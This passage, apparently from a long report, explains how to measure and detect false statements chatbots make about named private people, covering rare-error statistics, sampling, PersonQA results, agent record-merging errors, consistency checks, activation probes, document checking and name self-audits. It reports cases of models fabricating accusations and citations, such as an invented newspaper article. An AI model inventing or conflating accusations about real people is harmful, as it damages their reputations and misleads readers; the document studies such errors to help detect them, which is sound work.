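A test that finds no errors can rule out high error rates, but it can't show that the rate is zero. By the rule of three, if *n* independent answers contain no false accusation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from the same formula. An error rate *p* is hard to reconcile with a clean run of *n* answers if it would produce one less than 5% of the time, that is, if (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which reaches 0.05 when *pn* is about 3. Thirty clean answers are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, 300 with about 1%, and 1,500 with about 0.2%.

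Engineers use the rule in other fields. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies it to laser-based object detection and defines a unit of testing as a frame or recorded sequence that counts as one independent draw. Independence matters for chatbots too, because a stored answer shown to the next hundred people who ask counts as one draw.

Kaur works out how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces a certain harm in 1 of 1,000 answers or only 1 of 2,000, and initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. If a run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used safety test, finds no harmful answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 43%. If it finds one, the probability rises to about 61%, so neither result settles which rate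 is correct. A test of this size works well for more common harms. If the harm occurs in 1% of answers, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it entirely below 5%.

A person checking her own name doesn't need to know the error rate, because a single false accusation is enough for a complaint. Finding nothing should reassure her much less than she might expect.

### Why most alarms are false

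Since nobody can read millions of answers, a provider would have to use software to flag suspicious ones. The software's *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors. If errors are rare, precision can be very low even when recall is high.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 outputs contains a false accusation against a real person. This share is called the *prevalence*. The checker flags 90% of the false accusations and wrongly flags 1% of all other outputs. The first column of figures in the table shows the results for a million outputs.

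| | All outputs | Only outputs that allege wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| False accusations among them | 100 | 100 |
| False accusations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Other outputs flagged by mistake | 9,999 | 499 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |

The checker finds 90 of the 100 false accusations, but it also raises almost 10,000 mistaken flags. A human reviewer would have to go through about 112 flags to find one real error. If the provider instead notified the subject of every flagged statement, more than 99% of the notices would be wrong.

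The second column shows the effect of narrowing the search. Suppose 5% of outputs accuse someone of wrongdoing, and that all the false accusations are among them. A first filter picks out those 50,000 outputs, and the checker looks only at them. It finds the same 90 errors but also raises 499 mistaken flags, so about one flag in seven would be a real error.

The improvement comes entirely from the rise in prevalence from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. In both columns, the checker is 90 times as likely to flag a false accusation as any other output, so a flag multiplies the odds of a real error by 90. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become roughly 1 to 111, and odds of 1 to 499 become roughly 1 to 5.5.

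A real system would probably do worse than the second column. The filter could miss accusations that are gently worded, for example that the physiotherapist "left her previous clinic after questions about billing". If it missed a fifth of all accusations, overall recall would fall from 90% to 72%. The checker may also make more mistakes on this narrower set of outputs, because true and false allegations look so similar. If its false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 1%, precision would drop to about 3.5%.

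A single recall figure can also hide which kinds of error a checker misses. A checker that searches for supporting sources could, like a landlord who looks the claims up, flag the invented suspension but accept the namesake's conviction. If the test set consisted mainly of fabrications, the checker could easily have 90% recall overall while missing most conflations.

### Measuring the rate and finding the person

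Checking a random sample is a good way to measure how often a system makes false accusations, but a very poor way to find out whether it has accused a particular person. *Individual coverage* is the chance that a method finds an error about a given individual.

Suppose a provider's systems produce 100 billion outputs, and the provider draws 1 in every 100,000 at random, for a sample of a million. If 1 in 10,000 outputs contains a false accusation, the sample should contain about 100. Chance would usually move that count by no more than 20 either way, so careful reviewers could estimate the prevalence at between 0.8 and 1.2 per 10,000. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a model or to notice that an update has made false accusations much more common.

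Suppose that landlords, patients and others asked about the physiotherapist ten times during the same period, and each answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering the provider's sample. The chance that the sample included any of the ten answers is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰, or about 0.01%. If only one of the ten contained the fraud story, the chance that the sample included it is 0.001%. Across the whole system there would be about 10 million false accusations, and the sample would contain about 100 of them.

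The accuracy of the estimated rate depends mainly on how many outputs the provider checks, and a million is plenty whether they come from 100 billion or 100 trillion. But the chance of checking an answer about a particular person depends on the fraction of outputs it checks. The provider would have to sample about 26% of its traffic for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten answers about the physiotherapist, and 95% of it for the same chance of drawing the single false one.

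*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Conversely, a provider could know its error rate to within a few per cent but be able to name almost none of the people affected.

### Looking where errors are likelier

A provider can find more errors with the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where it expects them. In *stratified sampling*, it divides outputs into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and weights each group's results by the group's share of all outputs. If 1 in 10,000 outputs contains a false accusation, and all of these are among the 5% of outputs that allege wrongdoing, a sample of 50,000 from that 5% should contain about 100 false accusations, as many as a million drawn from all outputs. The provider would find a rate of 1 in 500 within the group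 and multiply it by 5% to get the overall rate.

The theory of once-seen facts also suggests grouping outputs by how many public records a person has, and sampling more heavily from answers about people with few. Answers about people with widely shared names would make another sensible group, because the AI may mix up people who have the same name.

Similar methods exist for generating test answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling. The tester draws answers from a model altered to produce the harmful output more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model accuses the physiotherapist in 1 answer out of 10, and the original does so in 1 out of 500, each accusation counts on average as a fiftieth of one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues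 (2026) describe a method that needs no second model. It repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, and in their experiments it was more efficient than plain sampling. A provider could use such methods to test many names without asking 1,500 questions about each. Someone with only a chat window could not, because the methods need access to the model's probabilities or to its unfinished answers.

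All these techniques rely on a good guess about where the errors are, and confirming that guess takes many checks. Suppose the provider checks 3,000 of the other 95% of outputs and finds no false accusations. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean more than nine times as many false accusations outside the group as inside it. To show that these outputs add no more than a tenth to the known total, the provider would need about 285,000 checks with no false accusations found. And if it samples a group very thinly, each error found there represents a very large number of others, so a single error can greatly change the overall estimate.

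Even with better targeting, any one false statement is unlikely to be checked. If the provider drew all of its sample of a million from the 5% of outputs that allege wrongdoing, it would check 1 in 5,000 of them. The false answer about the physiotherapist would be twenty times as likely to be checked as before, but the chance would still be only 0.02%.

To reach nearly everyone, the provider would have to run its checker on every output that alleges wrongdoing, which brings back the problem of false alarms. At the rates in the table, 100 billion outputs would produce about 59 million flags, about 9 million of them correct. Someone would then need reliable information about each person to tell the correct flags from the false alarms.

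## Laboratory tests of who gets false answers and whether software can catch them

Researchers can test these predictions by asking a model about people or things they already have facts about, and marking its answers right or wrong. They can then run checking software over the marked answers and count the errors it catches. Both experiments require the correct answers in advance, so private people such as the physiotherapist are hard to include.

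### Famous names and obscure ones

Two older tests found the pattern predicted by the theory of once-seen facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had models write biographies, split each one into short factual claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The models were less accurate about more obscure people. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took names and topics from real chatbot conversations and found that models made more errors about those without a Wikipedia page. The models in both tests are now obsolete, so the direction of the results is more useful than the error rates. Because *FActScore* relies on Wikipedia, even its most obscure people are much easier to look up than the physiotherapist.

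A more recent experiment found the opposite. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o about 50 prominent Hungarian companies and 50 obscure ones. An automatic web check of the 2,062 sources the models cited classed 52.7% of those for the prominent companies as fabricated, compared with 37.9% for the obscure ones. Varga attributes the difference to models fabricating most about things they partly know. They often refuse to answer about an unfamiliar company or leave it out, but recognizing a name is enough to trigger a detailed answer.

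This is weak evidence about people. The study examines invented sources rather than invented facts, it covers only companies, and the paper gives two different test statistics for its main comparison. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests a risk for the physiotherapist. If her name were unique, a model with almost no information about her might decline to answer. Press coverage of her namesake's trial could make the name familiar enough for the model to answer.

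Varga also found that questions about regulation drew fabricated sources 56.8% of the time, compared with 37.6% for plain factual questions. A landlord who asks whether a regulator has ever disciplined someone may therefore be more likely to get an invented reference than one who asks where that person works.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A model can reduce its errors by declining to answer, so a useful test has to report how often it errs and how often it declines. PersonQA, which OpenAI uses internally, comes close to such a test. It consists of questions about people, with answers drawn from publicly available facts. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), published with the models to describe their safety tests, gives PersonQA results for both and for the earlier o1. Anand's compilation of published test scores lists the results for GPT-4.5.

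| Model | Correct | Wrong | Remainder, probably declined | Wrong as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI did not publish the figures in the last two columns. They are based on the assumption that every answer that was neither correct nor wrong was a refusal or an admission of ignorance.

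The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI says this is because o3 "tends to make more claims overall". The company expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

When GPT-4.5 attempted an answer, it was less likely than o1 to be wrong. But it attempted nearly every question, so it gave wrong answers to a slightly larger share of all the questions than o1 did. This second measure is the better guide to the physiotherapist's risk, because the landlord will ask about her whether or not the model has any information.

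This trade-off persists in models released in 2026. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found that larger models were more accurate but not always more reliable. On the company's reliability index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it had one of the lowest hallucination rates.

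OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports hallucination results for three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only the flagged conversations. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistakes that users had flagged.

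Neither section includes separate results for questions about people or the rate at which the models declined, so it is unclear how far these improvements apply to the physiotherapist's case. The flagged conversations are also a poor sample of errors like the one about her, because users can flag only mistakes they recognise, and the landlord would not recognise this one.

PersonQA relies on public facts, and few exist about private people. Its headline rates also do not distinguish a wrong birthplace from a false criminal record. Testers would have to ask about real private people to measure their risk of harmful false statements directly, as some of the audits in the next section do.

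### Agents that merge two records

Even a perfect score on questions about one person at a time would not rule out conflation. An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as search, may open records about several people or things before it writes its answer. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) studied cases where an agent picks one of them and then describes it with details that the record for that person or thing does not support.

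They distinguish three types of error. Their tasks involved products and customer service, but each type has an equivalent for someone screening tenants:

- *Cross-entity misattribution* attaches a detail from one record to another. An agent that has opened pages about both women reports the namesake's conviction as the physiotherapist's.
- *Constraint-to-anchor projection* turns something the user asked for into a fact about the chosen item, which Zhu and colleagues call the anchor. A landlord asks for a list of applicants with past complaints, and the agent lists the physiotherapist and asserts that she has one.
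- *Anchor-slot fabrication* contradicts the chosen item's own record, with no other record or request to explain the error. The professional register shows no restrictions on her practice, but the agent reports one.

Zhu and colleagues exclude claims that have no source and contradict nothing in the record, which they class as ordinary hallucination. The table shows how often an agent's final answer contained at least one of the three errors.

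| Task | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 0.4% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 16.5% |
| Airline customer service | 4.5% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| Telecom customer service | 0.6% | 27.4% | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Shopping | 41.7% | 26.8% | 46.8% | 33.0% |

The shopping figures are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that involved several products. Even without the shopping figures, the rates range from 0.4% to 54.1%, so there is no typical rate to apply to false statements about people. The kind of error also varied. In telecom tasks, all the merge errors from Qwen and Llama were misattributions, while all of Mixtral's were fabrications. In shopping, between 63% and 96% of the false claims repeated something the user had asked for.

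In the shopping set, 30% to 56% of the runs in which the agent completed its task correctly still contained a merge error. An agent could similarly find the right physiotherapist, with the correct address and photograph, and still attribute someone else's history to her.

All four models have downloadable weights, and none is among today's strongest. For the customer service tasks, an AI model labelled the errors, and people checked a sample of 50 runs for each model and type of task. The tasks were also in one respect easier than telling two namesakes apart. Each product or phone account has its own record, so the agent only has to avoid mixing up the records. With two women who share a name, the agent first has to work out which web pages are about which woman, and the experiment did not measure mistakes at that stage.

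### Checking whether a model agrees with itself

One way to catch errors automatically is to look for inconsistency. A model that lacks a fact will often guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Semantic entropy* turns this into a score, in three steps:

1. The software puts the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
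2. It groups answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of a language model. "She trained in Leeds" and "Leeds is where she studied" belong together, although they share few words.
3. It measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose the software asks the model ten times why the physiotherapist left her last job. In four answers her regulator suspended her, in three she moved to be near her family, in two she wanted to run her own practice, and in one the clinic closed. The entropy is about 1.28, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. This is a reasonable sign that the model is guessing, and the software could withhold the answer without any outside information about her.

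Biographies are harder because they contain many claims. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered those questions from scratch several times. The method flagged a claim as suspect if the new answers varied widely. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. But the test was small, and everyone in it had a Wikipedia page.

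The method fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. If all ten answers attribute her namesake's fraud conviction to the physiotherapist, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if she really had been convicted.

Entropy can also miss a rare accusation. Suppose nine answers say that the physiotherapist has no disciplinary record and one says that her regulator suspended her. The entropy is only about 0.33 because the answers nearly all agree, but the landlord may have received the one accusing her. A checker should therefore compare his answer with the other nine, as a related method called SelfCheckGPT does. If the accusation appears in only 1 answer out of 500, the physiotherapist is unlikely to find it by asking the model herself. Software that already has the landlord's answer should catch it easily, because the other nine answers will almost certainly not repeat it.

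In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual questions up to 30 ways and separated errors that some rephrasing corrected from persistent errors, which no rephrasing corrected. Seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty missed about the same share of each, 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the others. A model that is wrong every time can still give different wrong answers, and detectors can pick up that variation.

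Kim and colleagues also counted what happened when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". Most of the persistent errors became admissions of ignorance. Persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all incorrect responses, and the detectors missed, on average, half of those that remained. Detectors differed widely, and the experiment used two small models and trivia-style questions. It still suggests that as a model gets better at declining to answer, its remaining errors will be harder to catch by looking for doubt. Those errors are likely to include a conflation supported by many consistent news reports.

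### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model may process an invented name differently from a real one even when its text sounds equally confident about both. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors, called *probes*, to pick up this difference. As the model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each *token* (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail.

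To train the probe, Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions, some of them about famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation, and labelled it as supported or not. Training on these labels set the probe's weights to pick out the patterns of activations that went with unsupported details. Once trained, the probe can score each token as the model produces it, with almost no extra computation.

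The table compares two probes with semantic entropy on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The simple probe only reads the model's activations, while the adapted probe also makes small changes to the model so that the signal is easier to detect. For each method, the table shows the share of invented details it caught at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
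|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Simple probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 71% | 95% |

Another common measure is AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen invented detail a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On long factual answers, semantic entropy scored 0.71, the simple probe 0.87 and the adapted probe 0.90. Semantic entropy's score rose to 0.81 on trivia, which fits with its having been developed for short answers.

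Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for real products. When they made a model stop and decline to answer as soon as the probe detected a likely invention, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers. The physiotherapist might welcome that trade, but users would notice the missing answers. If a provider ran a detector on all its traffic and it wrongly flagged one genuine detail in ten, the few real errors would also be hard to find among the false alarms.

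If the model invents a disciplinary case against the physiotherapist, with a case number and a hearing date, a probe has invented details to detect. It has less to detect if the model says only that her regulator suspended her, because she, the regulator and the clinic are all real and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues describe such false links between real things as the core limitation of their method, although their probes sometimes flag a whole false phrase. A conflation also consists entirely of real things, such as a trial that took place, a court that exists and the correct date.

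Training on the right kind of error may help. Zhu and colleagues trained a similar probe on merge errors from shopping tasks, and it scored 0.89 on new examples. The score rose to 0.96 when they added an estimate of how the activations would affect the model's next words. This suggests that a model's activations can contain some trace of a mix-up between two records. But 57% of the claims in that test were errors, far more than in ordinary use, and the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples about products. A probe for claims about people would need a similar collection of known merge errors, and most such errors are never discovered.

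People who can't access the activations of the model that wrote a text may still be able to check it with a probe. Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check text written by another, and the scores were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked its own model's text. A company that sells tenant reports could therefore check saved answers with an open model. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some of the true details in it.

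### Checking claims against documents

In the most direct check, software splits an answer into claims, searches for documents about each one, and uses a language model to decide whether the documents support the claim. This takes longer than a probe because a single sentence can contain many claims, and each may need several searches.

The labelling system that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probes works in a similar way. To measure its accuracy, they planted 904 factual errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The system, which uses Claude, found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the details that they had not changed. This was a favourable test, because the correct version of every passage was on Wikipedia. In a separate check of 50 details from real model answers, a human who searched the web agreed with the system 84% of the time. OpenAI uses an AI grader with web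 access to mark its own hallucination tests, so grading mistakes can also affect the error rates that developers publish.

Document checks do much worse on merged records. In the shopping test by Zhu and colleagues, the FActScore method had an AUC of 0.58, little better than chance, and another evidence checker, FacTool, scored 0.68. The evidence for a false claim often existed but described a different product or came from the user's own request. The fraud conviction poses the same difficulty because the newspaper reports of it are genuine.

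Showing the checker only the right documents was not enough. A language model that saw only the chosen product's own record scored 0.72 and caught 59% of the merge errors. A smaller program built to judge whether one text supports another did best among the outside checkers, at 0.83. In the physiotherapist's case, someone would first have to separate her records from her namesake's before a checker could be shown only the right ones.

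Software can also try to repair an answer. Zhu and colleagues replaced suspect claims with details from the chosen product's record, or deleted them if the record had no suitable detail. The share of runs with a merge error fell from 51% to 6%, and the corrected answers contained about 81% as many claims as the originals. The true improvement may be smaller, because the system that chose what to correct also scored most of the results. In telecom tasks, where replacements were often unavailable, deleting suspect claims without trying to replace them removed many more errors. The physiotherapist's records contain so little that most corrections to an answer about her would also be deletions.

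Adding outside information to a model's answer has a similar limit, because it helps only if the method finds the fact that the model lacks. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied external knowledge did better than any other approach but corrected only about 20% of the errors that persisted through every rephrasing.

### When there is nothing to check against

For a private person, that fact may not be online at all. A search for the invented suspension finds no document that supports it and probably none that denies it, since nobody publishes a notice that a physiotherapist has never been suspended. The software therefore needs a way to classify claims when a search finds no evidence either way.

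Obeso and colleagues' labelling system treats a detail as invented if there is too little information to judge it. This rule would flag the false claim that the physiotherapist was suspended. It would also flag the true statements that she once worked at a particular clinic and that she specialises in knee injuries, if neither fact is on the web. The opposite rule, which accepts a claim unless a document contradicts it, would accept the false claim along with the true ones.

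Software can still catch some false statements about her because a reasonably complete record exists. If her regulator publishes every suspension, her absence from the list is good evidence that a claim she was suspended is false, whereas finding nothing in a general web search is weak evidence. The software would have to locate the list and search it under the correct registration. It would also need records of past cases, because a register that shows only current restrictions cannot rule out a suspension that ended years ago.

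Invented evidence is often easier to detect than the false accusation it supports. When ChatGPT falsely accused Jonathan Turley of harassment, it quoted a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. A search of the newspaper's archive could show that the article was invented, but no database could show that Turley had never harassed anyone. Software could also check for false case numbers, web addresses and court dates.

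A checker can catch a conflation if public sources give enough detail to tell the two people apart. Press reports of the trial might state the defendant's age, home city and occupation, and the physiotherapist's web page and register entry might show that she was treating patients in another town while the defendant was in prison. The checker would have to compare these details before checking the claim itself. If the reports give only a name, it can conclude at most that they might be about someone else.

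No software can disprove a claim that the physiotherapist is rough with elderly patients, or that she left her last clinic after questions about billing. Such a claim may pass every check described here if the model makes it consistently and uses only real names and places.

A provider could still withhold the claim without proving it false. It could block any allegation of wrongdoing against a named person unless the software finds a document that supports the allegation and identifies the person by more than a name. This rule would block the billing story, the invented suspension and, if the software compared identities properly, the namesake's conviction. It would also block some true warnings about misconduct that no public document records.

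## Audits that ask models about named people

Someone can ask a chatbot about the physiotherapist and check the answers without waiting for a reader to come forward. A planned test of this kind is a *name audit*, and one that she runs on her own name is a *self-audit*. These audits produce new answers, not the one the landlord read, so their value depends on how well the names and questions represent those in real use.

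### Building a name audit

A professional association that wants to know whether a chatbot makes false accusations against its members first has to choose which names to ask about. A random sample from the professional register would represent the whole profession, while a list of members who had complained would make errors look too common. To find cases where the chatbot confuses one person with another, the association also needs similar names for comparison.

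Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, show how to choose control names. They took 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and gave each up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single letter, and one that was unrelated. They put each name into the same short text about an ordinary person and had three AI models label the person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone. Because only the name changed, any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

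When the text did not mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for the famous name than for the unrelated one. None of the three models did so when the text stated a different occupation. When applicant profiles contained little detail, GPT-5.6 Luna also rated leadership 0.22 points out of ten higher for a famous name, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it 0.28 points higher. A one-sentence reminder that the person might merely share a name with a public figure eliminated the mistaken labels.

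These models were labelling texts, and the namesakes were celebrities, so the results do not show how often chatbots make false statements about private people. But a landlord who pastes a tenant's application into a chatbot gives it a similar task. An auditor could submit the same application under the physiotherapist's name and under several similar names, then check whether the chatbot mentions the fraud conviction only under hers.

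The auditor also has to decide how much to tell the chatbot about the person. Suppose the person is a woman who shares her name with someone convicted of fraud. An answer that "a woman of this name was convicted of fraud" is true if the question contains only the name, but an answer that she was convicted is false if the question adds her profession and town. Some landlords will type only the name, so an audit needs both versions. It also needs a rule for scoring answers that leave unclear which of the two they describe.

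The wording of the questions matters just as much. Neutral questions such as "Who is she?" and "Would she be a reliable tenant?" test whether the model volunteers an accusation, while leading questions such as "Why did her regulator suspend her?" test whether it goes along with a false one. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) describes how to write leading questions for a city government's chatbot. Each question pairs a named politician with an invented controversy, such as a crime or plagiarism, and has to resemble something a resident would ask. An answer scores 1 if it contains the fake controversy and 0 otherwise. Applied literally, this rule would also penalise an answer that mentions the accusation to deny it, so the people or software doing the scoring need to distinguish denying the accusation from endorsing it.

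An auditor should report results for neutral and leading questions separately, because a model may agree with an accusation in a leading question even if it would almost never produce that accusation in response to a neutral one.

The auditor then asks every question repeatedly, in several languages and on each version of the model. With 200 names, five questions, three languages and ten repeats, one model version produces 30,000 answers. Ten repeats would still usually miss a rare accusation. The auditor should record the date, the exact prompt, the model version and whether web search was on, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a later change in the answers reflects a correction.

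Finally, auditors have to check the answers against reliable information and report the errors. They also need to count refusals separately, as was done with PersonQA. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle election questions in different languages, found that Google's Gemini answered only 2% of the questions.

Audits should also report the number of people affected. If 30,000 answers contain 60 false accusations, these might concern 60 members of the association or just one. Because false accusations can be concentrated on a few people, asking more questions about the same 200 members reveals little about how many other members are falsely accused.

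### Testing what a model links to a name

The most developed tools for these audits come from privacy research. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 test sentences for finding out which facts a model associates with a person, so that people can ask for those facts to be removed. The sentences cover 243 properties from the public database Wikidata, ranging from occupation and hair colour to "convicted of".

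WikiMem does not ask the model a question. It takes a sentence such as "Her occupation is physiotherapist", swaps in 100 other occupations, and measures how surprising the model finds each version. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the words. To allow for what the model would expect of anyone with a similar name, WikiMem also tries scrambled versions, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. At the setting Staufer used, the score for each occupation reduces to:

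score = average surprise after the scrambled names − surprise after the real name

Suppose the model gives "physiotherapist" a probability of 1 in 50 after her real name and 1 in 200 after each scrambled one. The score is ln 200 − ln 50, or about 1.39. If every false alternative scores lower, WikiMem treats the fact as memorised.

Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people, half of them well known and half less so. With Llama 3.1 8B, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of tests for the well-known group and 22.4% for the less-known group. All 200 people had a Wikidata entry, so the rate would probably be even lower for the physiotherapist.

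The scores depended heavily on wording. The 38.8% figure comes from a strict measure that favours facts the model gets right however the sentence is phrased. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any one phrasing worked, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%. The looser count is more relevant to detecting false statements, because a landlord can receive a false statement from a single phrasing. Adding true facts about the person at the start of the sentence lowered the scores, so the extra context did not simply help the model recognise the right person.

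### A tool for self-audits

WikiMem needs to know how probable a model finds sentences that it did not write, and commercial chatbots do not reveal this. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted the method for commercial models and built a browser tool for self-audits called LMP2, short for Language Model Privacy Probe. The user enters her full name, picks three features from a list of 50, and types in the correct answer for each. For each feature, the tool then works as follows:

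1. It takes up to five versions of a sentence about the feature, such as "[Name] lives in" and "[Name] is based in".
2. It ends each version with the first two letters of the correct answer, and then with each of 20 random two-letter combinations.
3. It tells the model to complete the fragmented last word and return nothing else. Five sentences and one correct answer make 105 prompts.
4. It ranks the completions by how often they appear and how probable the model finds them, after adjusting for how the model completes the same sentence about "This person".

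The user sees the top five completions and a confidence score, which is high if the completions converge on one value and low if they are scattered. The score measures only consistency, so a value with a high score can still be wrong.

Staufer and Morehouse first ran the method on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere Command A, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 4B. They used the names of 100 famous people and 100 synthetic names, which they made by recombining common first names and surnames and removing any that matched a real person they could find. The models were more confident about the famous people, though the gap was small for Gemini and Llama. Accuracy on the famous people, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, varied widely: Grok-3 scored 0.54, GPT-5 0.47, Qwen3 0.19 and Ministral 0.16.

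Some models were also confident about people who did not exist. They repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the North American dialling code, for a phone number. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a March 2026 follow-up by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, reports that such errors were most evident for the synthetic names. It suggests that models return a default answer when they have little or no information about a name. Ministral was the exception, with confidence close to zero for nearly all the synthetic names.

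A consistent answer can mislead anyone who checks a chatbot by asking it the same question repeatedly. If the physiotherapist gets the same answer ten times, she might conclude that it comes from a document about her, but it could equally be the model's default for anyone it doesn't recognise.

### What 303 people found about themselves

Staufer and Morehouse surveyed 155 EU residents about the idea before offering the tool to others, and 60% of those surveyed wanted to use it. Of the 50 features, respondents said they would be most concerned about a model producing their phone number, their place of residence or a medical condition.

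Another 303 people from 19 EU countries then used LMP2 to test GPT-4o, which was already an older model when the paper appeared. On average, 45% of its top guesses were correct, and for 11 of the 50 features it was right at least 60% of the time. The table shows some of the best and worst results, along with the features closest to an accusation.

| Feature | People who tested it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
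| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Convictions | 3 | 33% |
| Place of residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |
| Place of detention | 1 | 0% |

Two of the 11 features were tested on very few people. Only eight people were used to test the number of people someone had killed, for which the correct answer was presumably zero, and only three were used to test the awards someone had received.

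GPT-4o may have inferred many of its correct answers from the person's name. It was right 50% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% of the time for those who did not. It was also right 61% of the time on facts that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% on other facts, so some of its answers may come from training text about the participants.

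Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not just guessing the most common value, because it also did well on less common ones such as blue eyes. Another possible explanation is that five prompts in each set contain the first two letters of the correct answer, and few eye colours begin with "bl". The comparison with "This person" should remove some of this advantage. But when Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random letter pairs from none to 50 in a test on famous people, the share of memorised facts stayed between 53% and 54%. The prompts containing the hint may therefore account for much of the result, and a landlord asking an ordinary question would not provide that hint.

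For the physiotherapist, the main limitation is that LMP2 measures attributes, not accusations. A wrong eye colour does her no harm. The features for convictions and detention are closer to accusations, but a sentence that begins "She was convicted of" already assumes that she has a conviction. If the model completes it with "fraud", this shows which crime the model ranks as most likely after those words, not that a chatbot would tell a landlord she had a criminal record. Staufer and Morehouse say their method cannot predict how often the information would surface in everyday use.

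The participants also avoided the features that had worried people most in the survey. Fewer than 3% tested their phone number and fewer than 3% tested a medical condition, although 8% tested their residence. Staufer and colleagues suggest that people avoid sensitive items when the list also offers harmless ones. The same could happen with accusations, since someone may not want to type "fraud" next to their own name. A self-audit designed to find false accusations should therefore ask a fixed set of questions about crime, misconduct and debt unless the user turns them off.

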